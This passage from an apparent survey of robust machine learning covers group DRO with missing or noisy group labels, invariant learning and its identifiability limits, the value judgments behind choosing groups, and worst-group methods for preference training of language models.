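$$\min_\theta \max_q \max_{\hat g \in C} \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta;\hat g),$$

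where $\hat g$ is an assignment of all examples to groups and $L_g$ is a group's mean loss under that assignment. The set C contains the assignments that agree with the known labels and give every group about its expected share of the data.

If there are no group labels and the group shares are exact, the worst assignment puts the examples with the highest losses in the smallest group. The objective is then CVaR, with α equal to that group's share. Each known label rules out some assignments and brings the method closer to ordinary group DRO.

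As long as C contains the true assignment, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the true worst-group loss. Getting the worst-case loss down therefore guarantees a low training loss for every real group. Lokhande and colleagues estimate the groups' shares from the K labelled examples out of N, and prove that C contains the truth with probability at least

$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2} - 2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

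if each share may differ from its estimate by ε + δ. For Waterbirds, with 508 labels among 4,795 photographs, setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives a probability of about 84 percent. But the permitted difference is then 10 percentage points, about eight times the share of waterbirds on land. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups than it first appears.

In the experiments, about 10% of the training examples had group labels, except on CelebA, where about 5% did. The table shows percent accuracy on the minority group.

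| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 60 | 13 | 68 | 45 |
| Group DRO on labelled examples only | 44 | 36 | 67 | 40 |
| Worst-case assignment | 65 | 39 | 71 | 49 |
| Group DRO with all labels | 83 | 50 | 82 | 80 |

Worst-case assignment did better than discarding the unlabelled examples, but the coloured digits were the only data on which it closed most of the gap between average-loss training and fully labelled group DRO. The researchers also used group labels to choose settings. Of the five settings with the best overall accuracy, they kept the one that did best on the minority group.

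The estimated shares are reliable only if labels are missing completely at random. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population but its members are half as likely as others to disclose their membership, it will make up only about 5 percent of the labelled data. A larger ε allows for such errors but makes the worst case more pessimistic.

Ghosal and Li instead estimate the missing labels. They train a classifier on the labelled validation data to predict group membership, then count each training example towards several groups in proportion to the predicted probabilities. With labels for 988 CelebA photographs, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4 percent, while ordinary group DRO reached 88.7 percent with 182,637 labels. On Waterbirds, with a twentieth of the validation labels, it reached 89.2 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for JTT.

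These results are much stronger than those of worst-case assignment, though the experiments differ. However, the method has no comparable guarantee, because the classifier may put people in the wrong groups. Lokhande and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to guessing people's groups, because a system that predicts someone's race or sex may get it wrong or reveal what that person chose to conceal.

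### When group labels are wrong

Labels can also be inaccurate, for example when a developer infers income group from a postcode. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, study rules that compare groups, such as one that no group's loan approval rate may be more than 5 points below the overall rate. They prove that if a model satisfies such a rule for the recorded groups, it can break the rule for a true group by at most the total variation distance between that group's data and the data of the corresponding recorded group. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

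If the errors don't change a group's overall size, the distance is no greater than the share of its members with the wrong label. With 20 percent mislabelled, a model that meets the 5-point rule on the inaccurate labels could leave the true group 25 points below the overall approval rate. The same argument applies to error rates, so a model with a low worst-group error on inaccurate labels could have a much higher one on the true groups.

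Wang and colleagues offer two ways to guarantee that the rule holds for the true groups. The first requires the model to satisfy the rule for every distribution within the permitted distance of the recorded group. The developer needs to know only an upper limit on the mislabelling, but the result can be very cautious. The second uses the probability of each true group given each recorded label, which the developer can estimate from a small dataset that contains both. The recorded labels can even describe a different attribute, such as country of residence when the group of interest is defined by language spoken at home.

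The researchers tested both methods on Adult and on Taiwanese credit card data, after randomly changing the group labels of 10 to 50 percent of people. Training on the inaccurate labels without either method led to larger violations of the rules as the noise increased. Both robust methods satisfied the rules for the true groups on average, but made more prediction errors, especially the first method. The guarantees apply only to groups that have already been defined. Wang and colleagues stress that the boundaries between social groups are themselves contested, and that people at the intersection of two groups may still be badly served.

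### Choosing a model without any group labels

Recent work replaces the group labels used in model selection with something a developer can compute. *Discovering environments with XRM* did this in 2023 using imitated mistakes. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses true groups to tune the group-based methods in its comparison where labels exist, and estimated groups where they don't.

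Garg and colleagues divide each class into examples the model gets right and examples it gets wrong, then train separate outputs for these groups. On validation data, they assign each example to the group the model predicts and choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on the worst of these groups. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 86.1 percent on CelebA, compared with 90.7 and 89.3 percent for group DRO. On both datasets, it closed about nine-tenths of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO.

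They also checked how well their substitute ranked versions of a model during training. Its rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy, where 1 means the same order, was 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. It was only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits in which the rare group, the digit 8, was fairly easy to recognize. The substitute also estimates worst-group accuracy poorly. On CelebA it averaged 70 percent, while the true figure on test data was 86 percent.

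*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses a simpler substitute, accuracy on the worst class. For CelebA, this is the lower of the accuracies on blond and non-blond people. The method reached 92.2 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.4 percent on CelebA. Class accuracy is a useful guide here because the group with the lowest accuracy belongs to the rarer class, but it could miss a low-accuracy group within a class that has high accuracy overall. The Waterbirds result also benefits from the balanced backgrounds in the validation photographs, because the method retrains the network's last layer on half of them.

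Both papers combine a new training method with a new selection rule, so we can't tell from their scores how much of JTT's own loss the rules would recover. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found that, across five paired runs, selection without group labels produced an average accuracy 2.1 points higher than matched continued training, but a worst-group accuracy 12.6 points lower. In every run, the rule led to the same choice as minimizing validation loss. The paper concludes that a developer who wants high worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a justified substitute.

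Suppose the developer of the service with four cells of users runs JTT with two stopping times, producing models 1 and 2. Each run infers its own group of neglected examples, but the developer can keep only one model. Model 1 has the better worst-group result by language and model 2 by age, so the choice depends on whether the validation data record language or age. If they record neither, choosing by average accuracy favours model 1. Whoever labels the validation data therefore influences which model is kept, but only among those JTT has produced. If both models had worked badly for older native speakers, age labels would have revealed the problem without providing a better model.

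## Whether robustness settles the groups without a value judgment

A developer who sets a minimum group size, trains a reference model or labels validation data seems to be deciding whose errors count. Researchers who want robustness can reply that these are engineering decisions that will turn out to be right or wrong. On this view, groups are a tool for finding features that will stop working. Mistaking a duck on a lawn for a landbird wrongs nobody, but training a model to avoid the mistake makes sense if people will use it wherever ducks are found.

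*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a medical case that fits this view well. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, so it helps predict how common the disease is among a hospital's patients. Grouping the X-rays by hospital could expose the problem, and a developer could choose those groups without judging which hospital's patients deserve more attention.

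*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument more exact by using causation. It treats the direct causes of a label as its stable features, because the probability of the label given those causes stays the same when anything except the label itself is disturbed. Other features may predict the label well now and badly later. The right environments are then those that preserve the link between the causes and the label but change the other associations.

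A developer can also use this to decide when to stop splitting groups. For example, grouping patients by the weekday they were born achieves nothing unless some feature predicts the disease better for people born on some days than on others. The same reasoning fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that grouping by the misleading feature and the label worked better than grouping by the subgroups with unequal accuracy.

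### The same data from two processes

The argument assumes that we can tell which features will stop working. Lin and colleagues prove that we cannot tell this from the training data alone. Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which we can think of as the shape and colour of a digit. In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75 percent of the time and colour matches it 85 percent of the time.

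Two processes could have produced these data, each with two equally large environments. In the first, shape is stable, matching the label 75 percent of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. In the second, colour is stable, matching the label 85 percent of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each feature matches the label.

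| Features that match the label | Pooled data | Shape stable, environment 1 | Shape stable, environment 2 | Colour stable, environment 1 | Colour stable, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 |
| Shape only | 11.25 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Colour only | 21.25 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 |
| Neither | 3.75 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Averaging either pair of environments gives the pooled column. With the environment labels, a developer could see which feature's reliability changes. Without them, the two processes produce the same frequencies, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help the developer tell them apart.

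Lin and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the example. For any pooled data with stable and spurious features, some other process would have produced exactly the same data but with at least one of the spurious features stable. A method that receives only inputs and labels must therefore fail for one of the two processes unless it adds an outside assumption.

They tested this on the coloured digits, where shape is stable, and on a new version in which colour is stable. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10 percent of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

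| Training method | Colour spurious | Shape spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Average loss, stable feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL, which infers environments from a reference model's weaknesses, slightly outperformed IRM when colour was spurious. When shape was spurious, it did 62 points worse than average-loss training. The reference model relied on colour in both cases because colour was the better predictor, and EIIL then trained a second model to ignore colour.

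Creager and colleagues had already made EIIL fail by changing how many labels were wrong, but that also changed the training data. Here the frequencies are the same in both versions, so a developer could not have foreseen the failure from any check on the pooled data. People naturally favour shape because they know what digits are for, but that knowledge is not in the frequencies.

The theorem rules out one of the weaker defences of neutrality, that the groups are objective because an algorithm found them in the data. An algorithm that finds groups this way depends on an assumption about which features are spurious, and somebody chose the algorithm. But the theorem does not show that the choice of groups is a value judgment. In each version of the digits, there is a fact about which feature will fail, and IRM used that fact successfully once it had the environment labels.

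### Information that can identify the groups

Lin and colleagues propose using auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place at which somebody took a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns each example to one of K environments, possibly in part, using only Z. It then solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big].$$

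Here Φ selects the features, ω is a predictor that all environments share, and $\omega_k$ is a predictor for environment k alone. R is the average loss, $R_k$ is the part of it from environment k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much an environment would gain from its own predictor. If an environment would gain a lot, the selected features relate to the label differently there, and the penalty discourages the model from using them. The function ρ divides the data to make this penalty as large as possible.

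Suppose the coloured digits had dates, and each environment came from a different year. If shape is stable, colour's reliability changes from year to year while shape's stays at 75 percent, so training penalizes the use of colour. If colour is stable, the same split penalizes the use of shape. Splitting by date therefore resolves the ambiguity in the pooled data.

Not every kind of information works. Write H(Y | X) for the lowest expected loss with which anyone could predict the label Y from X. Lin and colleagues require two conditions:

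- For every division based on Z, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$, where $X_v$ are the stable features. Once we know those features, learning the environment must not help to predict the label.
- For every spurious feature $X_s$, some division based on Z satisfies $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for a fixed positive C. Learning the environment must improve a prediction that uses only the spurious feature.

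Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions guarantee that the method selects exactly the stable features. Lin and colleagues also prove that both conditions are needed. If Z carries extra information about the label, the method may discard a stable feature. If no division exposes a spurious feature, the method keeps it, because the feature improves predictions and incurs no penalty.

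A method that has access to the label when it forms environments violates the condition on stable features. It could put every digit whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in another, which would make shape look completely unreliable. EIIL can do this because it assigns each training example separately, so it has no general guarantee.

Somebody therefore has to know enough about how the data arose to choose Z. Z must not be a cause or an effect of the label, and any connection between the two must run through the stable features. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, models trained on satellite data from other continents had to recognize types of land cover in Africa. Average-loss training was 58.3 percent accurate and EIIL 64.8 percent. ZIN reached 66.1 percent with latitude and longitude as Z, but only 62.5 percent with climate. They attribute the lower accuracy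 to climate containing information about the land cover itself, which violates the conditions on Z.

They also tested ZIN on CelebA, replacing the usual task with recognizing smiling, for which gender was a misleading cue. Instead of gender labels, ZIN used up to seven other facial attributes that the researchers picked. Its worst-case test accuracy was 47.6 percent with one attribute, no better than average-loss training, 63.5 percent with four, and 67.3 percent with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0 percent.

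One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones. A smile lifts the cheeks, so that label may partly be an effect of smiling, and the rule for choosing Z excludes such effects. The results were still good, but the example shows how hard it is to be sure that a real attribute meets the conditions.

### Replies that need no outside information

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to remove the expert from this step. Their method looks in the data for features that are statistically independent of the label, which is easy to check, and uses them to form environments. They prove that such features meet ZIN's condition on stable features if the data are "faithful" to their causes, meaning roughly that no two causal influences cancel out exactly. But the method also requires that a suitable feature exists and that every spurious feature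 varies with it. In the example with shape and colour, both features predict the label, so neither could be used to form environments.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) give another reply in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, which concerns graphs, such as molecules drawn as networks of atoms. They assume that the environments vary every spurious part of the graph, and that stable and spurious parts differ consistently in how strongly they predict the label. They argue that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

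This condition excludes data in which the two features are equally predictive, but both processes in the counterexample satisfy it. When shape is stable at 75 percent, colour is the better predictor in both environments, at 80 and 90 percent. When colour is stable at 85 percent, it is again better in both, because shape reaches only 80 and 70 percent. The developer still needs to know whether the stronger predictor is the stable one. In Chen and colleagues' method, this knowledge comes in through an "assistant" model that should be sensitive to the spurious parts, much like EIIL's reference model.

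Creager and colleagues suggest getting the missing fact from validation data that contain the kind of shift the developer expects. The developer could then choose a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between the training and validation data. This method uses an observed example of the shift instead of a causal theory, but somebody must still decide whether the example resembles future use.

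### When labelled environments are not enough

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined what environments must be like when somebody supplies them. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that finding features that predict a label in the same way in every environment isn't enough to identify the label's causes. Under the paper's conditions, a set of features predicts this consistently if it includes all the direct causes and none of the label's effects, even if it also includes irrelevant features. The direct causes are the smallest such set.

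Even that result requires the environments to differ enough to reveal instability in every set that contains an effect of the label and in every set that leaves out a cause. Patel's simulations show that either requirement can be met without the other. Testing for stability in limited data is also hard. Two natural tests rejected a truly stable set 49 and 100 percent of the time, when they should have done so 5 percent of the time.

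The number of environments a developer needs depends on how the environments differ. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two sufficiently different auxiliary environments can be enough to recover a whole network of causes, provided that the hidden variables and the observed data determine each other exactly. In the simulations of *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), however, two environments left two candidate sets of features. Adding a third environment identified one set, which was a single feature in one case and a pair in another. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also requires that spurious features cannot compensate exactly for a stable feature the model omits.

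Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure the difference between environments with a number γ, which is larger when the spurious features shift more. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. In one class of problems, recovery becomes possible when the number of examples per environment reaches about

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

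where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number that are stable, and |𝓔| is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, which leaves the total unchanged. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. A developer would therefore gain more from one hospital with unusual equipment than from several that resemble those already in the data. Zhou and colleagues also show that some solvable problems may be out of reach for any fast algorithm, though this depends on an unproved assumption about the hardness of a related problem.

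None of these results contradicts Lin and colleagues' theorem. They use labelled environments in place of the missing information and state how those environments must differ. Whether two hospitals differ in the required way is a question of fact, but only people who know how each hospital produces its X-rays can answer it.

### What a forecast leaves open

Suppose the developer has this knowledge and can also forecast future use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define a robust model as one with some target, such as its accuracy in use, that stays within a tolerance when something else changes within a given range. A forecast can help set the range, but the developer must still decide the tolerance, which depends on the application. Freiesleben and Grote would tolerate less variation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from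 fraudulent academic publishers.

Choosing the range of shifts also involves more than prediction. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a model needs to withstand only the shifts we expect in deployment. This seems right, since any correlation would break under some possible shift. But Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which future data they have in mind. A "natural" shift might mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation could survive the first change but not the second.

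Bell and Wang read 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations to see why researchers objected to these correlations. A paper could give several reasons. In 126 papers, researchers objected that the correlations might not hold in new data, in 104 that they weren't relevant to the task, in 80 that they could cause harm, and in 53 that they led models to use different cues from people. Only 12 papers used a causal definition. In Waterbirds, the dataset's creators assumed that the background was irrelevant to the task, but a birdwatcher looking at a distant shape on a lake would reasonably take the lake into account.

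Giving up a spurious feature can also increase the error on data that haven't shifted, as Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. For example, in the version of the coloured digits in which shape is stable, a model that uses colour is right 85 percent of the time if nothing changes, and one that uses shape is right 75 percent of the time. If the correlation reverses as in the test data, the colour model's accuracy falls to 10 percent, while the shape model's stays at 75. If the probability of reversal is π, the colour model's expected accuracy is 85 − 75π percent, which is higher than the shape model's as long as π is below about 13 percent.

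Two developers could agree that the chance of a reversal is 5 percent and still choose different models. One wants the highest expected accuracy and uses colour, which gives 81 percent. The other uses shape because they cannot accept any risk of a model that is wrong nine times out of ten. Worst-group training matches the second developer's choice, because it optimizes for the worst mixture of groups regardless of how likely that mixture is. A developer with a full forecast could instead minimize average loss over the expected mixture, without a maximum over groups.

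### Hair colour and toxic comments

The factual and evaluative questions are fairly separate when the task is recognizing blond hair in CelebA. A photograph of a blond man shows blond hair whatever we think about gender, so people can agree that gender is an unreliable clue. The main factual question is how many blond men will appear in future photographs.

Sagawa and colleagues found that a model trained on average loss misclassified about half of all blond men. Group DRO raised accuracy on them by 41 points but lowered average accuracy by 2 points. By a rough calculation from these figures, blond men would have to make up about 5 percent of the photographs, roughly six times their share in training, before group DRO had the higher overall accuracy. This assumes that each group's accuracy stays the same and the other groups keep their relative sizes.

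A developer who expects such a change can justify group DRO by the forecast alone, but one who expects the share to stay below 1 percent must instead argue that errors on blond men matter out of proportion to the group's size. For an app that sorts holiday photographs, two points of average accuracy might be worth more than reducing those errors. If people had to pass the same check to prove their identity, misjudging half of all blond men would be a serious defect even if they remained rare.

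Toxicity detection is harder to divide up in this way. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) treats mentions of an identity as a spurious feature and tests models on data where its correlation with toxicity is reversed. IRM was more accurate than average-loss training on that data, so in this test the same method was better for both fairness and robustness. The paper estimates that a model relying only on identity mentions could reach at most about 10 percent accuracy on the reversed data, while one ignoring the correlation could reach 80 percent.

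On a real forum, it matters why mentions of an identity predict the toxic label. If a wave of abuse against one group caused the correlation, it may weaken when the abuse stops, and a developer can try to forecast that. But the correlation may also exist because labellers marked harmless remarks about the group as toxic. If future labellers do the same, the correlation will remain stable. A developer interested only in robustness would then have no reason to remove it, and the model would score better for keeping it on a test that used those labels. Objecting requires saying that the labels are wrong, and therefore taking a view about what counts as toxic.

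The causal theory does not resolve this, because it assumes that every environment produces the label from its causes in the same way. Suppose members of a group use a word among themselves that outsiders use as an insult, and labellers from two communities judge the word differently. The environments then produce the label in different ways. Somebody must decide whose standard defines toxicity before anyone can ask which features predict it reliably.

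Even with an agreed standard, someone must still decide how much average accuracy to give up to protect the worst group. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues report that EIIL raised worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points. Group DRO, which used supplied group labels, raised worst-group accuracy by a further 2.8 points and lowered average accuracy by another 1.5. A forum could use a forecast of how many comments will mention each identity to help estimate how often each kind of mistake will happen, but it would still have to judge whether deleting a harmless comment about Muslims is worse than leaving an insult to Christians online.

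## Groups of users in training on human preferences

If two communities judge the same word differently, the developer of a toxicity detector has to choose a standard. Preference training raises this problem far more often, because its labels record which answers people like, and people like different things. The groups are usually sets of users. Some methods use groups labeled in advance, for example by country, while others use groups inferred from people's choices or a reward model's scores. Developers must also work out which group is served worst, which is harder than comparing error rates because nobody observes how much a person values an answer.

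### Labelled groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of the worst-served group. Someone first labels every comparison with a group g. Training then solves

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; -\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,g)}.$$

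Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The model writes an answer to prompt x for group g with probability π, and the starting model does so with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The quantity h is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the loss falls as h grows.

The procedure updates the group weights as in group DRO, but after every comparison. It draws comparisons at random from the whole dataset, so a group with a tenth of the data comes up a tenth of the time. To correct for this, it multiplies both the loss in the weight update and the comparison's effect on the model by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number from group g. This factor is ten for a group with a tenth of the data.

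The method also adds the group's name or number to the prompt, which lets the model answer different groups differently. A large enough model could in principle satisfy every group, so the groups compete mainly over how much weight each gets in training rather than over a single shared answer.

In simulations with two equal-sized groups with different preferences, weighting comparisons by the inverse of group size had no effect, but worst-group training lowered the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, a squared-loss version of their method gave lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the same training without reweighting.

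The method gave more weight to the two countries that did worst. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so a developer who assumed that the smallest groups needed help would have picked the wrong ones. According to the researchers, the two countries did worst because the base model already handled them poorly.

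With countries as the groups, the method also protected the most common opinions within each country. For every survey question, the researchers treated the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. If 51 percent of Egyptians chose one option, training counted the views of the other 49 percent as mistakes.

### Assigning people to reward models

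Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do without group labels, but they need to know which comparisons came from the same person. They assume that the population consists of a few user types, each with its own reward function, and find the types by expectation-maximization, which alternates between sorting people and refitting models:

1. Choose the number of types and start with one reward model for each.
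2. Assign each person to the reward model under which that person's recorded choices are most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its own people.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the assignments settle.

Suppose one reward model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The products are 0.224 and 0.270, so the person joins the other model's type. Once the types are settled, the language model is trained by the max-min rule:

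$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward function of type u and the last term penalizes distance from the starting model. At each step, training finds the type with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise it.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested max-min training on GPT-2, using film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Training on a single reward function produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences did not conflict.

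In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 simulated two types of user, following instructions that gave each type its own preferences. The table shows results for one of three such datasets. Accuracy is how often a reward model predicted a type's choices, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the base model's when judging by that type's preferences. All figures are percentages.

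| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, types 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| One reward model, types 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| One reward model, types 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| One reward model, types 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| Max-min, two reward models | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

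A single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance once the majority was twice as large. The benefit of max-min is less certain. The clustering experiment used equal numbers of each type, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where max-min gained 1.5 points for one type and 8 for the other. On the other two datasets, the gains over equal mixing were between 0.8 and 2.9 points. With only 50 test prompts, each prompt accounts for two points.

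Expectation-maximization sorted every simulated user correctly within four rounds. This was possible because the simulation had two types of user and the researchers set the algorithm to find two. With real users, a developer has to guess the number of types. What the types represent also depends on the comparisons people were asked to make. If every pair of answers differs only in length, people with opposite views on religion but the same preference about length will end up in the same type.

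### Minorities too small for a type of their own

Guessing too few groups tends to hurt the smallest one. Suppose 60 percent of users like long, formal answers, 30 percent like short, formal ones, and 10 percent like long, informal ones. Each user compares two answers that differ in length and two that differ in tone, and picks the one they prefer 90 percent of the time. If the developer allows only two reward models, two of the three groups must share one. The table shows how much this increases total loss per 100 users, compared with having three reward models.

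| Types that share a reward model | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Long formal and long informal | 13.6 |
| Short formal and long informal | 22.9 |
| Long formal and short formal | 29.9 |

The best fit groups the smallest type with the largest. Their shared reward model scores formal answers higher because 79 percent of the choices it is trained on are formal. Max-min training then protects two types, neither of which represents the people who want informal answers. Their dissatisfaction doesn't show up as a low reward, because the reward model used for them gives high scores to the formal answers they dislike.

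A third reward model would fix the problem in this example. But each extra type leaves less data for the others, and a type with very few people may just reflect noise in their answers. Labelling groups in advance avoids the merging problem, as long as somebody has thought to list the group.

### Splitting answers by their reward

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer groups of a different kind. Their groups contain the model's answers to prompts, and users do not enter into it. During reinforcement learning, a classifier φ sorts these answers into two groups so that the groups' average returns (total rewards) differ as much as possible. The language model, with parameters θ, meanwhile learns to score well and to shrink the difference:

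$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta,\phi),\,R_2(\theta,\phi)\big).$$

R is the return, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two group averages. Training alternates between the classifier and the language model, so the groups keep changing. The method resembles EIIL's search for environments, and Zheng and colleagues follow EIIL in using two groups. They also reduce the penalty for moving away from the starting model on answers that probably belong to the low-scoring group, which gives the model more room to improve on them.

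They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and compared its answers with those from a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and its standard penalty. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, some of which were ties.

| Task | Full method, won / lost (%) | Without the variance term, won / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 40.4 / 25.9 | 31.1 / 30.1 |
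| Helpfulness prompts | 29.5 / 6.7 | 23.4 / 19.5 |
| Summaries | 34.1 / 17.7 | 29.3 / 24.4 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from the groups. Human judges gave similar results for the full method. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 rated the method about equal to DPO, with 29.6 percent of comparisons won and 29.5 percent lost.

None of this shows whether any group of users did better. The classifier identifies low returns, which come from a reward model fitted to all users' preferences together. If that model mainly reflects the majority's preferences, an answer that a minority dislikes can get a high return and be placed in the group treated as needing no help.

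The difference in returns can shrink without helping the lower group, as with Min-Diff, which penalizes gaps in false positive rates. Suppose two equally large groups have returns of 6 and 2, and λ is 1. The average and the variance are both 4, so the objective is 0. If the model gives the higher-return group worse answers until both returns are 2, the objective rises to 2, although neither group gets better answers.

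### Why max-min needs a common scale

Finding the user type with the lowest reward requires comparing rewards across types, whether the types are labelled or inferred. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that preference data do not support this comparison. In the usual model of choice, the probability that a person of type $u$ prefers answer $y_2$ to $y_1$ is $\sigma(r_u(y_2) - r_u(y_1))$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to all of a type's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

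Suppose two equally common types compare a short answer with a long one.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | 3 |
| Type B | 5 | 2 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
| Type A after adding 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Lower of the two, after the change | 5 | 2 |
| Average, after the change | 5.5 | 5 |

Type A picks the long answer 88 percent of the time under either set of numbers, and type B picks the short one 95 percent of the time. Max-min chooses the long answer under the first set and the short answer under the second, while the average favours the short answer under both. We could not determine from any amount of data which set is correct for type A, so whether max-min favours A or B depends on the constant that A's reward model ended up with.

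Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a rule scores an answer by combining the types' rewards for it. If the rule must rank answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the data, then, under weak technical conditions, it has to be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. That excludes max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's rewards. Among affine rules, they favour the plain average over users, because any other weights would count some people more than others.

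However, averaging assumes that everyone's scores share a common unit, though not a common zero point. The choice model uses the same σ for everyone, so it treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. Suppose type A's choices are noisier, and the probability that A chooses an answer is σ of half the difference in scores. The same 88 percent then implies that A prefers the long answer by 4 points instead of 2. Since B prefers the short one by 3, the average now favours the long answer.

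### Rescaling rewards and minimizing regret

Defenders of max-min can put the types on a common scale before comparing them. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, consider this step crucial, because a reward function that is lower than the others for every answer would otherwise dictate the result. They list several ways to do it, including subtracting each type's lowest reward and dividing by the spread of its rewards. Their own method replaces r with

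$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big],$$

which sets the zero point by the answers that the starting model would have written.

Another reply, from Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), is to minimize the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the highest reward it could have had. Adding 5 to all of type A's rewards doesn't change its regret, so the earlier objection no longer applies.

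Using regret means subtracting each type's highest reward from its rewards, which is another way of choosing the zero point. The table shows three such choices for the original example, where the model may give short answers some of the time and long ones otherwise. For each choice, it shows the mixture that is best for the lower-scoring type.

| Rescaling | Type A, short / long | Type B, short / long | Share of short answers |
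|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract own lowest reward | 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 40% |
| Also divide by own range | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 50% |
| Subtract own highest reward (regret) | −2 / 0 | 0 / −3 | 60% |

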